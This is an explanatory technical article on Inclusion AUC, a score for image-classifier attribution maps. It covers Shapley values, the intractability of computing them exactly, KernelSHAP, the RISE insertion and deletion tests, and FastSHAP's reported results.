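# Inclusion AUC: scoring image explanations by adding pixels in order of importance when exact Shapley values cannot be computed

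## Pixel explanations and why their exact Shapley values are out of reach

Inclusion AUC is a score for explanations of image classifiers. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number for each class it can recognise, such as 0.9 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". Many explanation methods rank the parts of the picture by how much they mattered to that output. To compute Inclusion AUC, an evaluator hides the whole picture, reveals its parts in ranked order, most important first, and measures how soon the classifier returns to its original answer. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) when the classifier's performance is plotted against the share of the picture revealed, and higher scores are better.

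Researchers often use inclusion AUC to score estimates of Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result among its contributors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 for games with several players. It would be natural to judge the estimates by comparing them with exact Shapley values, but nobody can compute those for an ordinary photograph and a standard classifier.

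### Attribution maps and superpixels

An attribution map gives one importance number for each pixel or region of an image, for one classifier and one class. A photograph of a dog with a ball has one map for "dog" and another for "ball". The number is positive if the region raised the class's score and negative if it lowered it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from causal analysis because most maps describe how an output compares with a chosen reference, and they show the effect of an intervention in the world only under further assumptions that authors rarely state.

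Single pixels are awkward units because adding or removing one seldom changes anything. Most work on Shapley values for images therefore uses superpixels, blocks of pixels that each count as one feature. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) divided images of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 superpixels, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. A superpixel shows its original pixels unless it is switched off, in which case other content replaces them.

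### What "switched off" means

Shapley values need a value function, which gives the classifier's output when only some of the features are known. For an image, $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. A standard classifier cannot accept an image with missing regions, so the hidden regions must be filled with something, and the choice of what to use matters a great deal. Researchers use three rules to make this choice.

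The simplest rule replaces the hidden regions with pixels from a fixed image, such as an all-black one, which papers often call the baseline. $v(S)$ is then the classifier's output on the combined image. A second rule fills the hidden regions from other images in the data, one image at a time, and averages the outputs. Conditional averaging is stricter because it averages only over images that agree with the visible regions, so that the filled-in pixels fit their surroundings.

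Conditional averaging is not directly possible for photographs, because no two share the same pixels. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that if every feature value of an input is unique in a finite dataset, fixing any one feature leaves only the input itself to average over, so all features receive equal credit whatever the model does. Jethani and colleagues avoided this by training a second network, called a surrogate model, on masked images to predict the original classifier's average output given the visible part.

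Each rule has its own exact Shapley values, which can differ widely. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, $x$ and $y$, and a model that returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Nearly all the data are split equally between (1, 1) and (1, 2). The input to explain is a very rare point, (5, 5), where the model returns 25. Under conditional averaging, $x$ and $y$ each receive 11.25, because $x$ is 5 only when $y$ is 5. Averaging over the data without that condition gives $x$ nothing and $y$ 22.5. A fixed starting point of (1, 1) gives $x$ nothing and $y$ 24.

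Sundararajan and Najmi regard credit for an unused feature as a defect. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features, they found that conditional averaging gave the other seven non-zero credit. Jethani and colleagues prefer the conditional rule because it gives such credit, since it measures the information a feature carries about the output. Both positions are coherent, and they answer different questions. An image's Shapley values are therefore not well defined until the averaging rule is named. According to Sarpong and Commey, conditional and unconditional averaging agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring patches of a photograph are not.

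### The formula and a worked example

Once the value function is settled, the rest is arithmetic. Adding a region $i$ to a set $S$ changes the output by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the region's marginal contribution to that set. Its Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes over all sets that lack it. With $d$ regions in all, gathered in the set $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

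The weights come from counting the orders in which the regions can be revealed one at a time. In each order, the output changes by some amount when region $i$ appears, and $\phi_i$ is the average of that change over all $d!$ orders.

Take a picture with three regions, A, B and C. With nothing visible the classifier gives the class a score of 0.1. A alone brings it to 0.5, B alone to 0.3, and C alone leaves it at 0.1. A and B together give 0.9, A and C give 0.5, B and C give 0.3, and the full picture gives 0.9. Three regions have six orders:

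| Order of appearance | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The Shapley values of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The formula gives the same value for A without listing orders. The empty set and the set BC each have weight 1/3, and B and C alone each have weight 1/6, so A's value is 0.4/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.4/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.5.

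The three values sum to 0.8, which is the full score of 0.9 minus the 0.1 that the classifier gives with nothing visible. For every value function, the Shapley values sum to the difference between the scores with everything and nothing visible, because the changes in each order add up to that difference. A alone adds 0.4 and B alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 is an interaction that appears only when both are visible, and the Shapley values split it equally between A and B.

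The additive property is called efficiency, and it usually comes with three other properties, or axioms. A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, as C does here. Two features that play the same part in $v$ get the same value. If one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. Shapley values are the only ones with all four properties. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values of a model's prediction and derived uniqueness from a slightly different list. Its main addition is consistency, which requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. These guarantees apply to $v$ and do not automatically carry over to the classifier underneath, which is how an unused feature could receive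 11.25 in the example above.

### The number of subsets

Three regions have eight subsets, so computing exact Shapley values takes eight runs of the classifier. Each additional region doubles that number. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and its number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. Grouping the pixels into superpixels greatly reduces the number of subsets, but still leaves too many. A 14 by 14 grid has 196 blocks and $2^{196}$ subsets, about $10^{59}$. Evaluating all of them at a billion classifier runs per second would take about $3 \times 10^{42}$ years.

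The large number of subsets does not prove that exact Shapley values are hard to compute, because there may be a shortcut. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's Shapley value as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so there is no need to go through the subsets. Decision trees also have fast exact methods under some of the removal rules. The question is whether neural networks have a shortcut too.

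Neural networks in general almost certainly have no fast method for computing exact Shapley values. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that exact computation is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid units, and even for logistic regression, a far simpler model. The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many settings of its variables make a logical formula true, and computer scientists consider its hardest members harder than NP-complete problems. The proof uses the efficiency property, by which the Shapley values add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output over the data. Anyone who had the Shapley values could therefore find the average by subtraction, but computing that average is #P-hard for these models even when the features are independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved the converse,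 that a fast method for the average would yield a fast method for the Shapley values. With even the simplest kind of dependence between features, the computation becomes intractable for trivial classifiers.

The subtraction argument does not show hardness for a fixed starting image, because the quantity to subtract then takes only one classifier run to compute. Exact Shapley values can still be hard to compute under this rule, which is the simplest and a very common one for images. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks with sigmoid units and for recurrent networks with ReLU units. The later *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines how the difficulty depends on the network's shape, using binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only the values −1 and +1. For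 these networks, the computation stays hard when the number of layers is constant but becomes feasible when the width of the layers has a fixed bound. The width result is of little help for image classifiers, which tend to be wide.

These results all describe the worst case, and Shapley values may be easier to compute for a particular network and picture. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of such cases. Its algorithm groups subsets into branches, such as all those that include region 5 and exclude region 9, and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the network's output over a whole branch at once. If the two limits are equal, the branch needs no further work, however many subsets it contains. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the branch on another region and computes limits for each part. At every stage, the limits combine to give guaranteed bounds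 on each Shapley value.

On tabular data, plain enumeration handled about a million subsets ($2^{20}$) and ran out of memory on the larger problems, while the new algorithm found exact values with up to $2^{25}$ subsets. It also took 34 seconds to find exact values for a handwritten MNIST digit divided into 8 by 8 superpixels, which has more than $10^{19}$ subsets. Boetius and colleagues attribute the speed to the value function being constant across many subsets. The choice of picture probably helped, because MNIST digits are light strokes on black and the starting image was all zeros, so hiding a background block changes nothing. The network was also tiny, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels. A colour photograph on a 14 by 14 grid has about $10^{40}$ times as many subsets and requires a much larger network. Boetius and colleagues call their work a first step.

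### KernelSHAP

In practice, then, people estimate. The estimator that others most often take as their point of comparison is KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which turns the weighted average into a regression. It looks for a number $\phi_i$ for each region such that the simple sum

$$v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

comes as close as possible to the true $v(S)$ across all subsets $S$, under the condition that it matches exactly when everything is visible. Closeness means least squares, with a weight for each subset of

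$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every subset included, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

The three-region picture confirms this. With $d = 3$, all six subsets other than the empty and full sets have the same weight, 1/3. The values 0.5, 0.3 and 0 for A, B and C predict the score correctly for C alone and for A with B. They are 0.1 too high for A, for B, for A with C and for B with C, so the squared errors sum to 0.04. Giving A and B 0.4 each would also add up to 0.8, but the squared errors would sum to 0.08, and no other division gives a sum below 0.04. Even the best fit has errors because a plain sum cannot represent the interaction between A and B.

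The full regression still runs over every subset, so it saves no computation. KernelSHAP reduces the work by sampling. It draws a limited number of subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, runs the classifier on each, and fits the regression to those alone. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single region is easiest to distinguish from the rest. On a grid of 196 superpixels, a draw is about 49 times as likely to show exactly one superpixel as exactly 98.

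KernelSHAP works with any value function, but according to *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), its standard form approximates Shapley values computed by averaging over other data without conditioning on the known features. For images, Jethani and colleagues ran it with a starting image of zeros and with their surrogate model, treating the two as separate methods. The version with zeros took 1,089.5 minutes for 1,000 photographs on one graphics processor, a little over a minute each.

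Newer estimators try to approximate Shapley values more accurately with the same number of runs. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) introduced one of them, OddSHAP, which fits only the odd component of the value function, the part that changes sign when visible and hidden features are swapped. OddSHAP can leave out the other component because it contributes zero to every Shapley value.

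### Nothing exact to compare with

KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the exact Shapley values as the number of sampled subsets grows without limit. This guarantee does not bound the error for any finite number of subsets, and a single run returns 196 numbers with no indication of their error. Repeating the run shows how much the estimates vary, but takes many more minutes per picture. Repetition does not help with a network trained to output Shapley values directly, such as the FastSHAP explainer of Jethani and colleagues, because the same image always produces the same map, even if the map is wrong.

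For small tabular datasets, converged estimates can stand in for exact Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP until it converged on datasets with 12 to 96 features, then used the result as the ground truth for evaluating other methods. One can also test estimators on models that have fast exact methods, such as decision trees, but the ranking may not carry over to neural networks. Boetius and colleagues checked this using exact values and found that TreeMSR, a recent estimator, performed erratically across their neural networks, a weakness that earlier tests on tree models had not revealed.

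Jethani and colleagues wrote that obtaining true Shapley values for photographs is "computationally infeasible". That is still usually the case, apart from a few experiments on coarse grids or with very long runs. When two estimators produce different maps of the same picture, there is then no exact map to show which is closer.

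## The 2018 insertion test: restoring pixels to a blurred image

An evaluator without an exact map can still test an estimated one on the classifier itself. If the top-ranked regions produce the classifier's answer, it should give nearly the same answer when shown only those regions. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a test based on this idea, called insertion. It is an early form of Inclusion AUC, with the classifier's probability for one class on the vertical axis. The companion test, deletion, removes the most important pixels first and corresponds to exclusion AUC, for which lower scores are better.

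A common alternative was to compare maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may rely on different evidence from a person. If it recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road is correct but scores lower when compared with a box around the car.

### Pixel-removal curves before 2018

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) had already tested maps by altering pixels in order of importance. Bach and colleagues flipped pixels of handwritten MNIST digits between black and white and recorded the network's score for the true digit. Averaged over all ten digits, the score fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and much more slowly when they started with pixels scored near zero. Some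 of the highest-scoring pixels were blank, such as those in the gap on the left of a 3 that distinguishes it from an 8, and flipping the top pixels turned threes into eights. Scoring a map against an outline of the digit would have given no credit for that gap. Bach and colleagues expected photographs to be harder, because a grey box hides a flower well but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise, starting with the most important block, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They stopped after 100 blocks, which cover 15.7% of the image. Their score was the average drop in the classifier's output over those steps and over 5,040 images, so a higher score was better. In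 2016, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* used the area under a removal curve as its score.

The removal curve existed before Petsiuk and colleagues used it. They set pixels to a constant value instead of filling blocks with noise, ran each curve until the whole picture had changed, and computed the area under the curve separately for each image. They also added the reverse test, which starts with a degraded picture and restores its pixels.

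### The RISE experiment

RISE, the method Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to test, makes an importance map by hiding random parts of the image with thousands of masks. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are on or off with equal probability. RISE enlarges the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. A pixel's importance is the average class probability over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

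The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture. The test's designers considered a plain canvas but worried that the first restored pixels could create false evidence. If those pixels happened to form an oval, for example, the classifier might report a balloon. Blurring removes most of the fine detail and leaves no sharp edges around the restored pixels. It also raised the scores of all the methods. For deletion, the designers chose a constant colour because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

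The 2018 study compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet photographs, explaining the class to which the classifier gave the highest probability. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses when superpixels are missing. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal activations and gradients. The sliding-window method covers one 64 by 64 pixel square at a time and records the effect on the classifier's output.

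| Method | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.727 | 0.666 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| LIME | 0.694 | 0.617 | 0.122 | 0.101 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.677 | 0.615 | 0.123 | 0.109 |
| Sliding window | 0.662 | 0.592 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

RISE came first in every column. Its insertion score on ResNet50 had a standard deviation of only 0.0006 over three runs, but this measures the variation caused by the random masks, not the variation between images, which can be large. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on newer classifiers in *What Pixels Are Enough?* and report an average insertion score of 0.822 with a spread of 0.147. A method could therefore lead by 0.03 on average and still lose on many individual images.

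### From a ranking to an area

The procedure is the same for pixels and superpixels:

1. Rank the regions from most to least important, with some fixed rule for ties.
2. Run the classifier on the starting image and record the probability of the chosen class.
3. Restore the highest-ranked region that is still hidden, and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until the whole picture is back.
5. Plot the probabilities against the share of the picture restored, and compute the area under the curve.

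Restoring 50,176 pixels one at a time would take too many runs, so Petsiuk and colleagues restored a fixed number of pixels per step.

Let $S_k$ be the set of the $k$ highest-ranked regions, so that $S_0$ is empty and $S_d$ is the whole picture. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the $d$ strips underneath:

$$\text{Inclusion AUC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v(S_{k-1})+v(S_k)}{2}.$$

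The three-region picture from the previous section has Shapley values of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. Restoring the regions in the order A, B, C gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The three strips have average heights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, so the area is 1.9/3, or 0.633. The order B, A, C gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and an area of 0.567. The reverse of the Shapley order, C, B, A, gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and an area of 0.300.

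Some programs average the recorded points instead of using trapezoids. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows that this hardly affects comparisons between rankings of the same picture. The sum of the points differs from the sum of the trapezoids by half the first value plus half the last, and both values are the same for every ranking.

If the probability jumped from 0 to 1 at a single step, the area would equal the share of the picture still hidden at that step. RISE's 0.727 on ResNet50 would then mean that the jump happened after about 27% of the pixels had been restored. Real curves rise more gradually, and very different curves can have the same area.

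### Only the order counts

The importance values are used only in the first step, to determine the ranking. Suppose a simplified RISE, with hard-edged masks, explains the three-region picture. Region A is visible in four of the eight subsets, and the average probability over those four is 0.7. The same average is 0.6 for B and 0.45 for C. These values are very different from the Shapley values, and C gets 0.45 even though it never changes the output. But the order is still A, B, C, so the RISE and Shapley maps both score 0.633.

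Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, demonstrated this on a photograph of a bird. They rescaled the values of one map in ways that kept their order but concentrated the importance more and more. The four resulting maps looked very different but had the same insertion and deletion scores.

This is a serious limitation when the score is used to evaluate estimates of Shapley values. An estimator could double every value, or return values that do not add up to the right total, without lowering its score. Small errors in the order also have little effect, because swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes only one point on the curve. In the example, swapping A and B lowers the second point from 0.5 to 0.3, which reduces the area by 0.2/3, or about 0.067. On a grid of 196 superpixels, one such swap can change the area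 by at most 1/196, or about 0.005.

Gomez and colleagues proposed three more measures that use the importance values themselves. Sparsity is the highest value in the map divided by the average, after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so narrowly focused maps score higher. It doesn't take the classifier into account, so a map can score well and still be wrong. Insertion Correlation is the linear correlation between each region's importance and the change in the class score when that region is restored. Deletion Correlation is the equivalent measure for removing regions.

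Gomez and colleagues applied the two correlations to six explanation methods and five classifiers with built-in maps. Insertion Correlation ranged from −0.12 to 0.04, and Deletion Correlation from 0.10 to 0.57, with RISE scoring highest on the latter. They do not regard the low values as proof that the maps are bad, because the methods were not designed to produce values proportional to the changes in the class score.

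Exact Shapley values would not always reach a correlation of 1 either. In the order A, B, C, the changes are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and their correlation with the Shapley values is about 0.92 because the changes come from a single order.

### Removing pixels instead of adding them

Removing the least important regions first produces the same pictures as insertion, in reverse order. In the example, removing C, then B, then A leaves AB, then A, then nothing, and the probability goes from 0.9 for the full picture to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. This is the inclusion curve in reverse, so its area is again 0.633. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, state the general rule that a picture with only its top $k$ features restored is the full picture with the other $d-k$ removed. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) reports that the two areas are also equal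 for text, with methods that give each word a single score.

The equality holds only if both curves are complete and use the same replacement for hidden pixels. Gevaert and colleagues masked at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion tests, which covers only one end of the curve. In the RISE experiment, insertion started from a blurred image and deletion ended with a constant colour, so neither test was the reverse of the other.

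Trędowicz and colleagues report two scores with confusingly similar names, a deletion AUC (lower is better) and a "pixel deletion" score (higher is better). The second is computed by removing the least relevant pixels first, up to 90% of the image, so it in effect measures an inclusion curve without its first tenth.

Removing the most important regions first is a different test. With the ranking A, B, C it produces BC, then C, then nothing, while insertion produces A, then AB, then everything. The two tests share only the full picture and the empty one. An exclusion curve for one ranking is the inclusion curve for the reversed ranking, read backwards, which makes it easy to fill in both scores for all six orders:

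| Ranking | Inclusion AUC (higher is better) | Exclusion AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.633 | 0.300 |
| B, A, C | 0.567 | 0.367 |
| A, C, B | 0.500 | 0.367 |
| B, C, A | 0.367 | 0.500 |
| C, A, B | 0.367 | 0.567 |
| C, B, A | 0.300 | 0.633 |

The rankings B, A, C and A, C, B tie on exclusion but not on inclusion. The two scores can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study two measures that each correspond to a single point on these curves. Sufficiency is the loss in the class score when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness is the loss when those features are removed. The paper shows that for some models, the two measures give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output.

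In experiments with photographs, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion scores improved as maps became sharper, while insertion rewarded maps that spread importance over more of the picture. It offers this as the reason why RISE does so well on insertion and its own method on deletion. The paper favours deletion because it tests the classifier on images close to the original, while insertion uses images close to the starting image, which is arbitrary and far from the photograph. That is a reason to distrust the points on an inclusion curve where few pixels have been added, but exclusion curves run to completion also end in nearly empty images.

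### The lowest, highest and random scores

An Inclusion AUC of 0.633 sounds mediocre, yet no ranking of the three regions does better. The first and last points of the curve are fixed at 0.1 and 0.9. If no partial picture scores below the first or above the last, the area must lie between

$$v(\varnothing)+\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{2d}\quad\text{and}\quad v(N)-\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{2d},$$

which here means between 0.233 and 0.767. Even these limits are out of reach, because no region alone brings the probability to 0.9. The actual range is 0.300 to 0.633.

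The limits depend on the classifier's confidence as well as the starting image. If the classifier gives the full image a probability of 0.5, the area cannot be much above 0.5 unless some partial images score higher than the full one. In the RISE experiment, every method had a higher insertion score on ResNet50 than on VGG16, which Petsiuk and colleagues attribute to ResNet50 being the better classifier. Comparisons are therefore reliable only between maps for the same classifier and the same images. Gomez and colleagues divide each deletion curve by its highest value, which removes some of the difference in confidence.

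Finding the best possible ranking for a photograph is as impractical as computing its exact Shapley values. The best curve can be built step by step from the best curves for smaller sets, but this requires the classifier's output on every subset. For text, *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps only a limited number of the best partial rankings. A similar search on superpixels would find an achievable score, but not necessarily the highest one.

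A random ranking is cheaper to test and shows how much of a score requires no knowledge of importance at all. In the example, the average over all six orders is 0.456. Without interactions it would be exactly 0.5, halfway between the first and last points. Hama and colleagues derived the general formula. On the scale used here, it reads

$$\text{average} = \frac{v(\varnothing)+v(N)}{2}-\frac{d+1}{2d}\sum_{|u|\ge 2}\frac{|u|-1}{|u|+1}\,\Delta_u,$$

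where $\Delta_u$ is the interaction among the regions in the set $u$. The only interaction in the example is the 0.2 shared by A and B, which lowers the average by 0.044. An interaction counts only once its last member has returned, and in a random order the last member of a group tends to come late. Classifiers that need several parts of an object together will thus give random rankings low scores, while those that can manage with any one of several parts will give them high ones.

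The RISE paper does not compare its method with a random ranking. Samek and colleagues had included one, and on one of their three sets of photographs, maps based on the classifier's gradients did worse than the random ranking. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports insertion scores for a random mask. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the random mask scored 0.31 starting from a blurred image, against 0.44 and 0.51 for two gradient methods and up to 0.85 for the paper's own masks. Starting from grey, the random mask scored only 0.13. The 0.31 does not carry over to ResNet50 or to another blur, but it makes it unlikely that chance accounts for most of the 0.66 to 0.73 in the RISE table.

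The random control is even more important for interpreting low scores. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) tested insertion on 2,000 ImageNet images with four classifiers. The random control scored between 0.115 and 0.233, and RISE scored between 0.439 and 0.546. Occlusion, which hides patches one at a time, scored below the random control on three of the four classifiers.

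In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) compared explanation maps with random noise on 5,000 small CIFAR-10 pictures. They measured accuracy instead of probability and stopped at 45% of the pixels. On a standard ResNet-18, Grad-CAM, computed at the network's first layer, was the only one of six methods to beat the noise on insertion. It was also the only one to do worse than the noise on deletion. They suspect this contradiction arises because partly hidden images are unfamiliar to the classifier. They may be right, but the two tests use different subsets of pixels, so they can disagree even when the classifier handles every image well.

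A fair control should also hide and reveal blocks the same size as those in the map under test. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently when they built their maps, because slight changes in pixel values can greatly alter a classifier's output. Restoring single pixels at random produces the same kind of speckled image, so a smooth map may beat that control partly because its restored pixels are adjacent. Shuffling the superpixels removes this advantage. The evaluator should average over many shuffles for each picture, because one random order in six would match the best score in the three-region example.

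## The 2021 FastSHAP experiment that named Inclusion AUC

Petsiuk and colleagues meant their insertion test for explanation methods in general, and none of the four methods they compared estimates Shapley values. Three years later, Jethani and colleagues introduced FastSHAP, a network that estimates Shapley values for a whole image in one pass. To evaluate its maps, they adapted the insertion test to compare Shapley estimators on images and called the resulting score Inclusion AUC.

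### Training an explainer without correct answers

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every picture. FastSHAP instead trains one network on many pictures, and the trained network returns 196 Shapley value estimates per class for each new picture. Training it on pictures paired with their correct Shapley values would require computing those values, which is the problem FastSHAP is meant to solve.

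Jethani and colleagues got around this by turning KernelSHAP's regression into a training objective. Each training step draws a picture $x$, a class $y$ and a subset of regions $S$, using KernelSHAP's weights to choose the subset. The network outputs its estimates $\phi_i(x,y)$, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared error

$$\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr)^2.$$

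The values of $v$ come from the surrogate model, so evaluating each subset takes one run of that model. Jethani and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest possible average error outputs exact Shapley values if its estimates are constrained to add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The proof assumes unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect training, so it does not bound the error of an explainer trained in practice.

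For tabular data, the FastSHAP paper made the estimates add up by dividing whatever was missing from the total equally among the features. It left this correction out for images. In the three-region picture, the best-fitting values for A, B and C without the constraint are 0.46, 0.26 and −0.04 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so each is too low by 0.04. KernelSHAP's weights depend only on the size of the subset, so dropping the constraint always shifts all the best-fitting values by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

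Jethani and colleagues report that FastSHAP produced good image explanations without the correction. Applying it to a finished map would not have changed their scores, because it adds the same number to every superpixel and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Agreement with the classifier on 1,000 images

On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues could compare FastSHAP's estimates with converged KernelSHAP values. They could not compute true Shapley values for images, so there they had the more modest aim of measuring how well a map identifies informative regions.

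The researchers used two datasets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ordinary photographs. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224. They divided the images in both datasets into a grid of 14 by 14 superpixels, so one superpixel in an enlarged CIFAR-10 image covers slightly more than two original pixels in each direction.

The test labels each of 1,000 images with the original classifier's top prediction. It then reveals the superpixels in ranked order, from 0 to 100% of the image. At every stage, a separate evaluation model, trained on randomly masked images to imitate the original classifier, predicts the class. The height of the curve is the share of images for which this prediction matches the label. Exclusion AUC uses the same evaluation model but removes the highest-ranked superpixels first.

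Jethani and colleagues call the height of the curve "top-1 accuracy". They use the term for agreement with the original classifier, although it usually means agreement with the true label. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the top regions of a good map should lead the evaluation model to predict "dog" too. This is the right choice for explaining a classifier, because its mistakes need explaining as much as its correct predictions do.

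At each stage, an image scores 1 if the evaluation model predicts the same class as the original classifier and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the evaluation model's confidence. An Inclusion AUC of 0.78 therefore means that the predictions matched 78% of the time, averaged over all images and stages. The curve starts above zero because all 1,000 images look the same when fully hidden, so the evaluation model predicts one class for all of them, which matches the original classifier's prediction about a tenth of the time if the classes are equally common. The curve can end below 1 because the evaluation model is a different network, and its prediction can differ from the original classifier's even for a complete image.

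### The scores and the run times

The experiment compared FastSHAP with seven other methods. Three of them estimate Shapley values: KernelSHAP (with a starting image of zeros), KernelSHAP-S (which uses the surrogate model) and DeepSHAP (a faster approximation designed for neural networks). Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad use the classifier's gradients. CXPlain is a trained explainer like FastSHAP, but its targets are not Shapley values. For the gradient methods, Jethani and colleagues summed the importance within each superpixel. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

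| Method | Inclusion, CIFAR-10 | Exclusion, CIFAR-10 | Inclusion, Imagenette | Exclusion, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.78 (0.77–0.79) | 0.42 (0.41–0.43) | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) | 0.51 (0.49–0.52) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 (0.77–0.79) | 0.64 (0.63–0.65) | 0.77 (0.75–0.78) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.86 (0.85–0.87) | 0.54 (0.52–0.55) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.61 (0.60–0.62) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) | 0.52 (0.51–0.53) | 0.74 (0.73–0.76) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |
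| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 (0.73–0.75) | 0.55 (0.54–0.56) | 0.73 (0.71–0.74) | 0.65 (0.64–0.67) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) | 0.70 (0.69–0.71) | 0.73 (0.72–0.75) | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) |
| DeepSHAP | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) | 0.65 (0.64–0.66) | 0.74 (0.73–0.75) | 0.69 (0.68–0.71) |
| CXPlain | 0.71 (0.70–0.72) | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.60 (0.58–0.61) |

FastSHAP has the lowest Exclusion AUC on both datasets, though on Imagenette it is only 0.01 below Grad-CAM. Jethani and colleagues describe its Inclusion AUC as second only to that of KernelSHAP-S. This is true for Imagenette, but on CIFAR-10 DeepSHAP does slightly better than FastSHAP.

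The inclusion scores on Imagenette range from 0.72 to 0.82, and five of the eight methods score between 0.72 and 0.74. The exclusion scores on the same images range from 0.51 to 0.72, a spread about twice as wide. Since all the methods explained the same images, comparing their scores image by image could separate them better than the intervals do, but the paper gives only the averages.

The table has no row for a random ranking, so it does not show how much of a score like 0.72 comes from information about importance. A random ranking should have the same Inclusion and Exclusion AUC on average, because in both tests the evaluation model sees a random selection of superpixels at every stage. SmoothGrad's two scores are nearly equal, at 0.73 and 0.72 on Imagenette and 0.72 and 0.70 on CIFAR-10. This does not prove that its ranking is random or establish what a random ranking would score. But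 it makes it quite plausible that a random ranking would score around 0.7 here, which is most of the 0.82 achieved by the best method.

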